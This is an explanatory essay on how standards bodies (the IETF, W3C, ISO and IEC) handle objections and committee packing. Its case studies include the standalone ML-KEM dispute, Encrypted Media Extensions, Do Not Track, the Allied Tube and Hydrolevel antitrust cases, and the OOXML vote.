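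The same division of labour can also hide concentration. Large companies favour one of the five main subject areas, which combines core web technology, advertising and privacy. All four major browser makers focus on it, as do several companies that depend on advertising revenue. Much of the work is meant to protect people's privacy while still letting advertisers collect data about them. People who want less data collection may find that many companies in the groups working on privacy depend on it.

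### Countries at ISO and the IEC

ISO and the IEC work through national bodies, so most of the available figures are by country. Nearly every large industrial country takes part in almost all of their committees. According to SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China, Germany was a participating member of 189 IEC committees and subcommittees in November 2021, China of 188 (94% of the total) and Japan of 186.

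Leadership was less evenly spread. One country holds each committee's secretariat, whose job ANSI, the American member of ISO, describes as administrative leadership. Germany held 36 IEC secretariats, the United States 27, Japan 23, France 22, the United Kingdom 19 and Italy 14. These six countries ran about 70% of the committees. China, which sat on almost as many committees as Germany, ran 11.

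The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* reports that China is now the most active participant across ISO and the IEC. The number of leadership positions it holds has grown between five and 17 times over the past few decades, while some Western countries' shares have levelled off or fallen. The United States still holds more than 100 secretariats in ISO and its joint committees with the IEC, by ANSI's count.

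The IEC has tried to attract a wider range of countries, with limited results. Alshadafan (2023), in *Governance and Inclusiveness of International Standard-Setting*, studied two decades of its records and found that a country's participation still depends heavily on the strength of its electrical industry. A few emerging economies have become much more active, but most of the global South still plays a marginal role. Free membership would do little to change this, because a country without an electrical industry has few engineers to send and little reason to take part.

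### What the counts leave out

A large delegation does not necessarily have much power. When the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology met in Chengdu in November 2025, 29 of the 100 or so delegates were Chinese, according to SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*. China was hosting, which made it cheap to send people, and each national body has one vote however many delegates it brings. The W3C also gives each member organisation one vote. A larger delegation can still follow more discussions, draft more text and make a position look more popular than it is.

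Records of who works for whom are also unreliable. Perkins, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Internet Standards Data*, point out that the records may omit a consultant's clients or the fact that one company owns another. The IETF's database contained 282 versions of the name "Huawei" in May 2026. Researchers who miss some of these will underestimate how many authors work for the same company.

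Changes in working habits can also distort trends. W3C groups have almost entirely replaced their mailing lists with GitHub, a website for developing software and documents, so anyone counting only emails would think that almost everyone had left the W3C. The IETF is also using GitHub more, so its email archives are a less complete record than they were in the period that Khare and colleagues studied.

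Centrality has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't reflect what people say. Someone who objects to every draft and provokes long arguments can look as central as someone whose advice everyone follows. Perkins and colleagues add that people also exert influence through agenda-setting, reputation and private conversations, little of which appears in the archives. They recommend talking to participants as well as counting them.

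None of these studies tests whether concentration makes standards worse. Researchers could start by checking whether RFCs from a narrow circle of authors need more corrections, using the error reports that the IETF community already collects. Even that would miss some of the most powerful people. A browser maker's decision not to implement a specification may matter more than anything on the mailing list, and the manager who made it may never have sent an email there.

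## What happens to people who object at the IETF and W3C?

An engineer who thinks an IETF draft is dangerous can object, and the rules entitle her to an answer, but she cannot vote the draft down because the IETF holds no binding votes. How much the right to an answer protects her depends largely on who judges the answer, usually the working group's chair. The W3C has a formal procedure for objections and sometimes puts disputes to a vote of its members, but in two of its best-known disputes the losing side left.

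### The path of an objection

A person who objects first writes to the working group's public mailing list. Other participants reply, the authors may change the draft, and the chair decides whether the group has dealt with the objection. When the draft seems finished, the chair opens a "last call", a period of a few weeks for final comments.

If the chair finds rough consensus, the draft goes to an area director, who supervises a set of working groups. The area directors form the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which holds a second "last call" for comments, this time from the whole IETF, and then decides whether to approve the draft. A single area director can hold a draft back until the authors resolve a stated problem, although the IESG has a procedure for overriding that director if no others object.

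An objector who thinks the chair misjudged the matter can complain to the chair, then appeal to the area director, the IESG, and finally the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a committee that oversees the internet's technical design. She has two months to appeal each decision. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that supports the IETF, hears only complaints that the rules themselves are unfair.

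### Answered, not counted

*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014; RFC 7282) gives chairs detailed advice on judging rough consensus. The IETF approved the document, but it does not bind chairs. Resnick wants them to look for unanswered objections instead of agreement. A chair who asks whether everyone is happy with format A will always hear complaints, so it is better to ask whether anyone cannot live with format A, and why. A person who preferred format B but can live with A has joined the consensus.

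In one of Resnick's examples, a hundred people support a protocol and a few object that it will congest the network because it has no way to slow down. Nobody replies to them, so there is no rough consensus, no matter how many people then write that the document is ready. The group must consider the problem, but it may decide that the problem is not worth fixing.

In the opposite, more controversial example, five of a small group's six active experts want to keep a well-tested algorithm, and the sixth wants a more elegant, untested one that suits his hardware. The others explain why it is riskier. He then recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues, to write in and support him. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply. The chair may still declare rough consensus for the tested algorithm, with five people for it and a hundred against, because the group has answered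 the only objection.

By the same reasoning, some agreements that look like consensus are not. If objectors give up from exhaustion, their objection still needs an answer. If two factions each drop their complaints about the other's proposal, the document contains two unsolved problems. Van Elteren and Kleshnina model both cases as stand-asides, and Resnick asks the chair not to mistake them for consensus.

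At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal, partly because hums are hard to count. The chair uses the result to decide where to start the discussion, for example by asking opponents of the more popular option what is wrong with it. Some groups have tossed a coin to decide which proposal to examine first, but they still had to fix or abandon that proposal if they found a fatal flaw in it.

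### An ideal that practice may never have matched

Resnick wrote the document because he thought the IETF was losing this habit. He admits that "more and more of our actions are now indistinguishable from voting" and that majorities often prevail without considering the minority's concerns. He adds that some chairs declare the loudest hum the winner.

Crocker (2013), reviewing an earlier draft, liked the ideal but doubted that the IETF had ever followed it. He remembered rough consensus in the 1990s as mostly meaning a clear and strong majority, and said chairs used hums almost entirely to find one. The IETF's older guidelines, under which the group's "dominant view" should prevail, partly support him. He also thought it fragile to let one chair decide whether an objection stands, because one person can easily get this wrong.

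Resnick reminds dissatisfied objectors that they can always appeal. Another reviewer, in *Last Call* (2013), called this "a cop-out" and wrote that people were more often walking away and saying the IETF was broken. The reviewer wanted chairs to explain their reasoning for each technical objection and the group to reach rough consensus on that explanation too. The published version kept the reminder about appeals and promised a reasoned explanation only "at some level".

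### Who chooses the judges?

Area directors and IAB members hear the appeals, so it matters who appoints them. Under the IETF's selection rules, a nominating committee fills about half of the posts each year. Its ten voting members are drawn at random from volunteers who have recently attended several meetings, helped run a working group or written RFCs. The draw uses a published method and public random numbers, so anyone can check it. At most two members may have the same employer.

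The committee interviews candidates, collects confidential comments and picks one nominee for each post. The IAB confirms the nominees for the IESG, and the Internet Society's board confirms those for the IAB. The IAB therefore hears appeals against decisions made by people it confirmed.

Filling the ten seats by random draw makes it hard for a company to campaign for its own candidates. If 30% of a large pool of volunteers worked for one company, the draw alone would give that company three or more seats about 62% of the time. The limit of two seats per company prevents this. But because the pool contains only experienced participants, the draw reproduces whatever outlook they share and excludes anyone who left after a bad first meeting.

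### One lock or two?

A dispute over the encryption of web traffic tested these rules in 2025 and 2026. In TLS, the protocol that protects most connections between browsers and websites, the two computers first agree on a secret key. For years they used elliptic-curve cryptography to do this, which a large quantum computer could break. Someone could record traffic now and decrypt it once such a computer exists.

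ML-KEM is a newer method that should resist quantum computers. NIST, the American standards agency, selected it through a public competition and standardised it in August 2024. Computers can use it alone or combine it with an elliptic curve in a hybrid, where an attacker has to break both. Kernel-Error's *Post-Quantum-TLS wird ernst* (2026) reports that hybrids already protect about 70% of browser traffic to the network company Cloudflare. The dispute was about whether the IETF should also publish a specification for ML-KEM alone, and nobody involved wanted to stop the hybrids.

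The benefit of combining ML-KEM with elliptic curves in a hybrid depends on two uncertain events. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone finds a serious weakness in ML-KEM while today's traffic is still sensitive, and a 30% chance that a quantum computer breaks elliptic curves in that time. If the two are independent, the chance of exposing the traffic is 5% with ML-KEM alone and 1.5% with the hybrid. If the quantum computer is certain to arrive in time, the hybrid offers no extra protection. These percentages are illustrative, because nobody has a failure record from which to estimate the real ones.

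Opponents of the draft thought that pairing ML-KEM with a traditional key exchange, known as a hybrid, gave extra protection for little overhead. Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, put that overhead at 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing. The public key for the middle version of ML-KEM is 1,184 bytes, so the extra data adds less than 3%. Opponents also feared that buyers would take any RFC as an endorsement. Sardar (2026), in *Analysis of Hybrid Key Exchange and Standalone ML-KEM in TLS 1.3*, concluded that hybrids were preferable until a powerful quantum computer existed.

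Supporters replied that some customers needed the standalone version to meet government security rules, and that products already used it. They also thought that hybrids added work for people who build and maintain software, and that the elliptic curve would eventually be useless. Dukhovni (2026) replied to Lee that publication would give people who chose standalone ML-KEM a stable specification, without recommending that choice.

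### From the chairs to the IAB

The working group's chairs asked on 1 April 2025 whether to adopt the draft, and two weeks later declared consensus to adopt it. The cryptographer D. J. Bernstein complained the same day. He had designed the elliptic curve in the most widely used hybrid and helped to design competitors to ML-KEM.

For months the argument was mostly about procedure. In June, the area director Paul Wouters declined to process Bernstein's complaint for two reasons. Bernstein had sent it from an email account that might ask people to pay $250 before their replies got through, and in it he rejected the rights over contributions that the IETF requires participants to grant. The steering group, the IESG, found in its response, *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), that the email filter was not a valid reason to refuse a complaint but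 that the dispute over rights was. It denied the appeal on 1 October and gave Bernstein 14 days to resubmit the complaint.

Bernstein had also argued that officials must discuss complaints in public. The IESG disagreed, saying the rules require it to publish its decisions and reasons but allow it to deliberate in private.

Bernstein appealed again on 15 October. This time, the IESG (2025) decided that one question deserved an answer: whether the chairs had been right to find rough consensus. It referred the question to Wouters, whose handling of the complaint Bernstein was appealing against.

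The IETF (2025) published Wouters's ruling on the group's mailing list more than six months after the original complaint. He found that 23 people had supported adoption, six had opposed it and one was ambivalent. He listed their names but not their employers. The ambivalent participant would have preferred not to adopt the draft but was "okay if we do", which in Resnick's terms counts as joining the consensus.

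Wouters also answered the objections, pointing out that nobody knew of a basic flaw in ML-KEM, that the IETF was not phasing out older methods used alone, and that adopting the draft would let the group write the warnings. He thought it odd to urge a rapid move to post-quantum methods while arguing that they might be fundamentally flawed. This last answer is weak, because a person can reasonably worry about both quantum computers and ML-KEM, and the hybrid still protects users if only one of its two methods fails. He concluded that the opponents' case rested mainly on personal opinions about risk and trust. That was partly true, but his side had no measured failure rate either.

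Bernstein took the dispute to the IAB. In a complaint on his website, cr.yp.to (2026), he objected to an October 2025 post in which Wouters had reportedly described the dispute as "30+ TLS participants" against Bernstein alone. Wouters later counted 30 people on all sides combined.

The IAB denied an appeal on 30 June 2026. In a clarification that Wouters (2026) quoted in the thread Lee had started, the IAB said that the area director's first description of the adoption call "did not accurately describe the record", and that he later gave a more precise one. It did not accuse him of bad faith or find that the chairs had exceeded their discretion.

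That standard of review is lenient, because an appeals body that asks whether a chair's judgement was permissible can uphold one it would not have made itself. Resnick's document says a technical error is always a valid ground for appeal, but these appeals dealt mainly with procedure, and none settled how risky standalone ML-KEM is.

### Three last calls

Meanwhile, the working group held three last calls on whether to publish the draft. After the first, the chairs wrote on 7 December 2025 that "we do not have consensus to publish the document as is" (*Complaint regarding recent TLS chair actions*, 2026). They opened the second in February 2026. By late March they planned to ask separately about changes to the text, according to an email quoted by Preuß Mattsson (2026).

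In the third, announced in the IETF's *WG Last Call* (2026), the chairs asked directly whether the group should publish a document on standalone ML-KEM. This time they promised to stop discussing the draft if there was no rough consensus.

Repeated calls can favour a proposal. If each call independently had a 40% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 78% of the time. Real calls are not independent, and there is good reason to ask again after changing a text. Still, the supporters needed to succeed only once, while the opponents had to block the draft in every call until the chairs offered to drop it.

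Both sides knew about vote stuffing by then. Lee had urged readers of a cryptography mailing list to take part before "the vote closes July 8". Wouters (2026) replied that this was an attempt to stuff the ballot in an organisation that doesn't vote. Another reader, in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (2026), thought "room packing seems to be happening" and admitted to being part of it. The same person asked why the IETF had put Bernstein's posts under moderation, which the announcement had not made clear.

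The chairs declared rough consensus on 19 July. Ivezic (2026) reports in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* that they put support at "roughly 7/10" among existing participants and people with demonstrated expertise, and said that raw numbers alone did not establish consensus. Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's team on post-quantum cryptography, asked for the numbers and the method behind the judgement. Joseph Salowey, one of the chairs, replied that no threshold defined rough consensus and that they would not release a more detailed analysis.

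In its *Last Call* (2026), the IESG then invited comments from the whole IETF until 13 August. The record of Connolly (2026), *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3*, shows that by October, about 18 months after the adoption call, the draft had passed the IESG and was waiting for final editing.

### Did the objectors get an answer?

The objectors got several changes to the text. It now includes a warning about randomness that ML-KEM reveals to the other computer, which the security researcher Jacob Appelbaum had raised, and an acknowledgment that a hybrid stays secure as long as one of its components does. The draft will be an informational document instead of a formal standard, and the official registry will mark its methods "N". According to Connolly's text, this means the IETF "has made no statement about the suitability" of a method. The most widely used hybrid is on the standards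 track and is marked "Y", for recommended.

Sardar, who had pressed for more formal analysis, said that a revision had resolved his technical objections but recorded no opinion on publication, so a simple count of supporters and opponents would miss him. Tanja Lange, another cryptographer, wrote shortly before the third call closed that the group had addressed none of her concerns. Nadim Kobeissi continued to object that the standalone version lacks the protection of a second component.

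The outcome is defensible under Resnick's advice, since a group may consider a risk and decide to accept it, but the way the chairs reported it is harder to defend. Resnick advises chairs to ask newcomers for reasons and discount those who have none. These chairs instead gave a percentage that counted only established participants and recognised experts. That filtered people rather than arguments, and nobody outside could check whom the chairs had left out. Explaining why each main objection had failed would have helped more than the percentage, and one of Resnick's reviewers had asked for exactly that 13 years earlier.

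Bernstein suspects capture, and the titles of his posts, indexed by cr.yp.to's *NSA and IETF, part 9* (2026), include the question of whether an attacker can "simply purchase standardization of weakened cryptography". The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, promotes post-quantum methods for national security systems. His suspicion has a precedent in Dual EC, a random-number generator that NIST standardised. Many cryptographers believe the NSA designed it with a back door.

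The record of this dispute does not establish capture. Other standards bodies, including two that write specifications for mobile networks and one for Wi-Fi, also wanted a stable document to cite. Nobody has shown that ML-KEM is weak, and the IETF recommends the hybrid. However, Ivezic notes that RFC 9980, which covers the OpenPGP system for encrypting email and files, allows lattice methods like ML-KEM only in hybrids, which suggests that a different choice was possible. The groups behind the two documents have different users, so the comparison does not show which was right.

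By using "N", the IETF also avoided making a claim about risk that anyone could later check. If ML-KEM fails, the registry will not have been wrong, but a buyer who saw only that an RFC existed may have been misled. Wouters had argued that the group should decide whether an RFC was useful without considering how outsiders might read it.

### Who never gets as far as objecting?

Bernstein, an established cryptographer, was willing to argue for more than a year, but many people are not. Corinne Cath, an anthropologist who spent several years studying the IETF, describes in *Loud Men Talking Loudly* (2023) a culture in which harsh argument passes for technical honesty. She argues that formally open procedures can hide how unwelcoming this culture is, particularly to women, people from outside North America and Western Europe, and civil society advocates.

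Her evidence comes from observation and interviews, so it can show how people are discouraged but not how many leave or which technical problems go unreported. Some bluntness may be useful, because a polite group can let a bad design pass. But a chair who looks for unanswered objections finds only those somebody has raised. If speaking up is unpleasant, silence on the mailing list is weaker evidence that a draft is sound.

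Engineers whose companies pay them to defend a draft can keep arguing longer than a volunteer who objects to it. Under rough consensus, a group can't dismiss an objection just because most members disagree with it, but the volunteer may still run out of time or energy to pursue it.

### Formal objections at the W3C

W3C groups also seek consensus, but a chair may proceed despite dissent. Anyone who still disagrees can register a formal objection, giving reasons and preferably proposing a change that would resolve it. Until 2023, W3C director Tim Berners-Lee or his delegates ruled on these objections.

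The W3C's director could overrule formal objections. This concentrated a great deal of power in one office, but the director did not always side with large companies. Google, Apple and Mozilla, which all make browsers, formally objected to a standard for decentralised identifiers, which let people identify themselves online without a central registry. The director overruled them in 2022.

A W3C Council now decides objections at the W3C. A new Council is formed for each dispute from the W3C's chief executive and the members of two standing committees, the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group. Member organisations elect all of the Advisory Board and most of the Technical Architecture Group. Staff try to broker an agreement before the Council meets. The Council then upholds or overrules the objection and publishes its reasons, and members who disagree can add a minority opinion.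 If enough member organisations ask for an appeal, the whole membership votes.

The Council gives the decision to more people, but W3C members choose most of them, and most members pay to belong. The Council is too new for anyone to know whether it treats outsiders better than the director did.

### Encrypted Media Extensions

The first appeal that W3C members voted on concerned Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), a standard that lets web pages play encrypted video through a browser component that controls copying. Its editors came from Google, Microsoft and Netflix. Film studios required copy protection, and browsers already supported EME while the W3C was debating it.

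The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, opposed the standard. Some countries make it illegal to bypass copy protection, even for a lawful purpose. The EFF feared that companies would use these laws against researchers who looked for security flaws in browsers or people who adapted video for disabled viewers. As a compromise, it offered to accept the standard if W3C members promised not to sue people for such work.

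Berners-Lee overruled the objections in July 2017 without requiring that promise. He argued that video companies would use copy protection whatever the W3C did, and that EME was safer for users than the browser plug-ins it replaced. The EFF gathered enough support to force a vote. Of the 185 members that took part, 108 supported publication, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. The W3C published the standard on 18 September 2017, and the EFF resigned the same day.

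About 31% of those voting opposed EME and 58% supported it, which would have exceeded ISO's limit of one quarter opposed. In its resignation letter, the EFF said that many members' representatives privately disliked EME but their employers supported it. If so, even a recorded vote failed to show what the experts thought. But the EFF was on the losing side, and nobody else can check private conversations.

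The dispute also shows that consensus on a technical document can leave out legal questions. The group could agree on how a browser should handle encrypted video, but the EFF's main objection was about who might later be sued. The EFF's proposal would have changed the members' legal promises but not the specification.

### Do Not Track

The W3C could not find a text that both sides of the Do Not Track dispute would use. Do Not Track is a browser setting that sends websites a signal asking them not to track the user. In 2011, the W3C set up a working group to define the signal and how websites should respond to it.

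The group easily defined the signal but had trouble defining how websites should respond to it, because its members included privacy advocates, browser makers and companies that earned money from tracking. Advocates wanted websites to collect much less data, while advertisers wanted to keep collecting it for purposes such as measuring their audiences. Advertisers also objected to browsers that turned the signal on by default.

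In July 2013, the chairs of the W3C's Do Not Track group rejected an advertising industry proposal as the basis for further work. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher who had helped develop Do Not Track, resigned from the group that month because he saw no realistic prospect of agreement. The Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry association, left in September. The remaining members produced detailed drafts of two documents, but few websites acted on the signal. The W3C closed the group in January 2019, citing insufficient use, without adopting either document as a standard.

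Losing the argument inside the group did advertisers little harm, because no website had to obey a voluntary signal. Advertisers could tolerate having no standard, but the users who had switched on the setting had no alternative.

### What a minority can win

| | Standalone ML-KEM | Encrypted Media Extensions | Do Not Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Public list, three last calls, several appeals | Formal objections and a members' vote | Years of discussion |
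| Reasons | A detailed ruling on adoption, but no published weighing for the final call | Published decision by the director | Published explanations from the chairs |
| Delay | About 18 months from adoption call to IESG approval | A few months for the appeal | More than seven years, with no standard |
| Change to the outcome | Warnings and no recommendation | No binding promise to protect researchers | No adopted standard |
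| Veto | None | None | None in the rules, but websites could ignore the signal |
| Exit | The main critics kept objecting | The EFF resigned | Prominent people on both sides left |

How much objectors gain from delaying a standard depends on what happens in the meantime. Opponents of standalone ML-KEM used the delay to get warnings into the text. Websites that tracked their users could keep doing so as usual for each year that there was no Do Not Track standard. Opponents of EME gained little from a few extra months, because browsers were already shipping it.

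Objectors also differ in how much their leaving affects a standard. When advertisers left the Do Not Track group, the standard lost much of the cooperation it needed. The EFF had no browser or video service to withhold, so EME worked just as well after the EFF resigned. The W3C lost a persistent critic that would probably have objected the next time a group discussed copy protection.

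## What stops a company or agency from packing the committee?

An IETF chair who follows Resnick's advice can disregard a hundred recruits who bring no new argument, because the IETF does not count votes. Many other standards bodies count them, and a company that is losing the argument there may find it easier to bring in more voters than to persuade the existing ones. These bodies try to prevent this by requiring supermajority votes and limiting how many seats one side may hold. In the United States, a competitor who loses business because of a packed vote can also sue.

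### A four-vote margin

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private American organisation, publishes the National Electrical Code, a set of rules for wiring buildings that it revises every three years. Many states and cities copy the code into law, and private laboratories rely on it when they certify products. In 1978, the company Carlon asked NFPA to add a flexible plastic tubing for carrying wires through walls and floors. The tubing competed with steel conduit made by Allied Tube & Conduit.

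The panel responsible for that part of the code first rejected the tubing, then approved it in December 1979. The decision still had to pass NFPA's annual meeting in May 1980, where anyone who had been a member for at least 30 days could vote. Allied and other steel companies agreed to sign up enough new members to win the vote. Allied paid the dues and expenses of 155 people, according to the *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*.

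In the transcript of the oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc* (1988), Allied's own lawyer said the recruits included executives, sales agents and the wife of a sales director. The steel companies had 230 votes in all. Group leaders directed the recruits with walkie-talkies and hand signals, and the recruiting cost more than $100,000, according to LexPlug's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*. The meeting rejected the tubing by 394 votes to 390.

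Low turnout made this possible. Only about 2.5% of NFPA's 31,500 members voted. Allied's recruits were about 0.5% of the membership but 20% of the voters. Without the steel companies' 230 votes, the tubing would have won by 390 to 164.

### Why the rules were no defence

Carlon appealed within NFPA, lost, and then sued Allied under antitrust law. The jury found that Allied had followed NFPA's rules but had "subverted" its consensus process and unreasonably restrained trade. It awarded $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples.

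The trial judge set the verdict aside. American antitrust law does not apply when companies jointly lobby a government, even dishonestly, and the judge thought NFPA was much like a legislature because so many governments adopted its code. An appeals court disagreed. The Supreme Court upheld the appeals court by seven votes to two on 13 June 1988, according to Ballotpedia's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc. (1988)*.

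The Court reasoned that NFPA is a private association and that the people voting had a financial interest in the result, so protection for lobbying did not cover harm the code itself caused in the market. Carlon had claimed only for sales it lost in that way, not for sales it lost because a state or city had made the code law.

Companies can still argue their case. The government's brief accepted that giving a standards body accurate information about a rival product's dangers would not normally break antitrust law. At oral argument, one justice suggested that the recruiting had been within the rules. Carlon's lawyer, Fredric Yerman, answered that "there was a loophole and they drove a truck through the loophole". But he thought it would probably have been acceptable for the steel companies to phone existing members and urge them to attend.

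The steel companies may have been right about the danger. There was scientific evidence that the tubing was hazardous in a fire, and NFPA's directors still doubted its safety when they turned down a later request from Carlon. The code allowed the tubing in 1984, but only in buildings of up to three storeys. Even so, the vote was not evidence about fire risk. If 155 people vote as one company tells them to, their errors are perfectly correlated, so their votes provide no more information than a single judgement.

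### Two volunteers and a letter

Two volunteers in the right posts can have an effect similar to packing a meeting with many people. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a boiler code that 46 states had adopted by the early 1980s. The code requires heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low, because a boiler without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel, a smaller company, sold a version that waited briefly before acting, so that bubbling water would not trigger it. In early 1971, Hydrolevel won over one of M&M's important customers.

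The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes M&M's response. John James, an M&M vice president, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a delay met the code. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who answered it.

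Hardin treated his answer as an "unofficial communication", so the rest of the subcommittee did not have to see it. An ASME employee signed it without checking it, and it went out on ASME stationery. It warned that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay. M&M then instructed its salesmen to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

The warning did not follow from the code, which specified the water level at which the fuel had to be off. Suppose the water falls by one centimetre a minute and the device waits 30 seconds before cutting off the fuel. The fuel will still be off in time if the installer mounts the device at least half a centimetre above that level.

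By the time Hydrolevel complained in 1972, James had become the subcommittee's chairman. ASME replied that the code did not prohibit delays, but it added a cautionary paragraph that James had suggested, and customers remained wary. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported the story in 1974, ASME investigated and cleared its officials without discovering that James had helped write the original question. His role came out in 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sold all its assets for salvage value, except its lawsuit.

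This was part of a pattern. An M&M executive wrote in 1973 that the company owed much of its success to James's skill in persuading code-writing bodies to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products". The executive called this a "planned strategy" and credited it with winning M&M more than 70% of the market.

Six of the nine justices upheld the verdict against ASME. Five of them held that a standards body is liable when its volunteers misuse its name, even if it neither approved of their actions nor gained from them, because only the body can take systematic steps to prevent this. Justice Powell, dissenting, pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and feared that ASME would stop answering them. Instead, ASME began to publish the questions and its answers. While reviewing them for publication, it found and corrected a few technical errors.

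Antitrust law leaves an important gap in protecting safety. Carlon and Hydrolevel could both claim for lost sales. But if every manufacturer in an industry wants a lenient limit and they pack a committee to get it, none of them loses sales to the others. A person whom the product later injures will usually have no antitrust claim.

### How ISO counts votes

A company cannot sign up voters for ISO's final ballot, because only national bodies vote. A draft passes if two-thirds of participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. Participating members are countries that have committed to taking an active part in the committee's work, including by voting. Other national bodies can vote too, but they have less influence because their votes count only toward the one-quarter limit. A company that wants a particular result can therefore try to win the vote inside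 a national committee or encourage friendly countries to become participating members.

People accused Microsoft of doing both with Office Open XML (OOXML), the file format for its Word, Excel and PowerPoint documents. Microsoft took the format to Ecma International, an industry standards association. Ecma published it and, in December 2006, submitted it to the joint committee of ISO and the IEC through a "fast track" that puts a finished industry standard straight to a vote by national standards bodies. ISO had already approved a rival format, ODF, which IBM and other competitors supported.

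OOXML failed both tests in the first ballot, which closed on 2 September 2007, according to Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007). National bodies could change their votes after a meeting to resolve their comments. When the period for changing votes ended on 29 March 2008, OOXML passed both tests (ISO, 2008).

| Test | Threshold | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
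| Participating members in favour | At least 66.7% | 53% | 75% |
| All national votes against | At most 25% | 26% | 14% |

### New countries and new companies

The joint committee grew from 30 to 41 participating members in the six months after OOXML entered the fast track, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *Critics*. The eleven new members included Malta, Jamaica, Pakistan and Côte d'Ivoire. Seven of the eleven voted for OOXML but did not vote in a later ballot on another subject, according to *Name'n and Shame'n Where the Credit is Due*, a blog post by an ODF supporter. This suggests they joined mainly to vote on OOXML.

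The newcomers may not have changed the result, however. The published percentages match 17 votes out of 32 in 2007 and 24 out of 32 in 2008. Removing seven votes in favour would have lowered support in 2007 from 53% to 40%, but OOXML failed that year even with them. If the same seven countries voted for it again in 2008, removing them would have left 17 votes out of 25, or 68%, just enough to pass.

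The surge also harmed unrelated work. Several of the new countries had joined the subcommittee for document formats, which more than doubled in size within a year. Bryan (2007), the outgoing head of one of its working groups, called the trend "standardization by corporation" in *Report on WG1 activity for December 2007 Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1/SC34/WG1*. He wrote that about two-thirds of the new members ignored ballots, as did half of the members overall. A ballot counted only if at least half of the participating members voted, so several drafts with enough support failed because of low turnout.

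In Sweden, the surge took place inside the national committee. BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007) reports that 23 members joined the Swedish standards body shortly before the vote, some only the day before. The committee supported OOXML by 25 votes to 6, with three abstentions, according to The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* (2007).

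Nothing in the Swedish rules prevented this. The Local's *Microsoft accused of buying Swedish votes* (2007) reports that a small company's fees were 2,000 kronor for membership and 15,000 to join the working group. At that rate, 23 places would have cost 391,000 kronor, or about $52,000. Unlike the companies that joined in Sweden, Allied's recruits had to join 30 days before the vote.

A Microsoft employee had emailed two partner companies to ask them to take part, and mentioned marketing support. Microsoft's *Open XML* says this was against company policy and that the employee withdrew the message within hours. It also says that IBM had phoned companies to recruit votes against OOXML, and that Google had joined late too. A spokeswoman for the Swedish body confirmed that "both sides joined very late". The body annulled the vote, and Sweden abstained. Linux Pro Magazine's *Swedish OpenXML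 Vote Declared Invalid* gives the official reason as one participant having voted twice, rather than the recruiting.

### Four appeals

National bodies had sent in 3,500 comments with their first votes. Removing duplicates left just over 1,000 issues, which delegates had five days to settle in Geneva in February 2008. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the outcome. South Africa complained that delegates had discussed only 67 of Ecma's 1,027 responses and voted on the rest without discussion. It also objected that multinational companies could influence many national bodies at once and produce "block-voting".

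The heads of ISO and the IEC answered the appeals in a memo that Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008) reproduces. They noted that the delegates had approved the voting procedure, by 29 votes to none with two abstentions, and had discussed every issue a country had named as a priority. They accepted that nobody had released the revised text before the final vote, but called this irrelevant because the rules let countries decide from the original draft and a list of changes.

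The memo also treated several objections as matters for the national bodies to judge, which they had done by voting. This is a weak answer to a complaint about how the votes came about. An appeal needed support from two-thirds of the members of ISO's and the IEC's technical boards to proceed, and none of the four got it. Requiring a large majority protects minorities when a new standard is up for approval, but makes it hard for them to get an appeal heard.

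Some countries changed their votes because the draft had improved. Denmark switched from opposing to supporting OOXML after the Geneva changes, according to ABC News' *Voting Continues on Microsoft's OOXML*. NIST, which had one of 17 votes on the American committee, also cited the changes when it backed the revised draft.

Effi, a Finnish digital rights group, looked for signs of improper influence and found that countries with a reputation for corruption were more likely to support OOXML in 2007. Effi reported that the pattern did not recur in 2008, when most of the votes against came from such countries. Both sides recruited voters, as the rules allowed, but the record does not show how many countries would have voted differently without that recruitment.

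ISO has since changed whose votes count when several committees work on a standard together. Only participating members of the lead committee used to count towards the two-thirds test, so the choice of lead committee could affect the result. ISO now counts the participating members of all the committees involved, with one vote per country.

### Two ciphers from the NSA

The same two tests can stop a powerful sponsor. In 2013, the NSA published Simon and Speck, two encryption methods for small devices such as sensors, and the United States later proposed adding them to an ISO standard. Delegates from several countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, objected. They thought the NSA had explained too little about its design choices, and they remembered the suspected back door in Dual EC. The NSA replied that more than 70 papers by outside cryptographers supported the security of Simon and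 Speck, and that it knew of no way to break either one.

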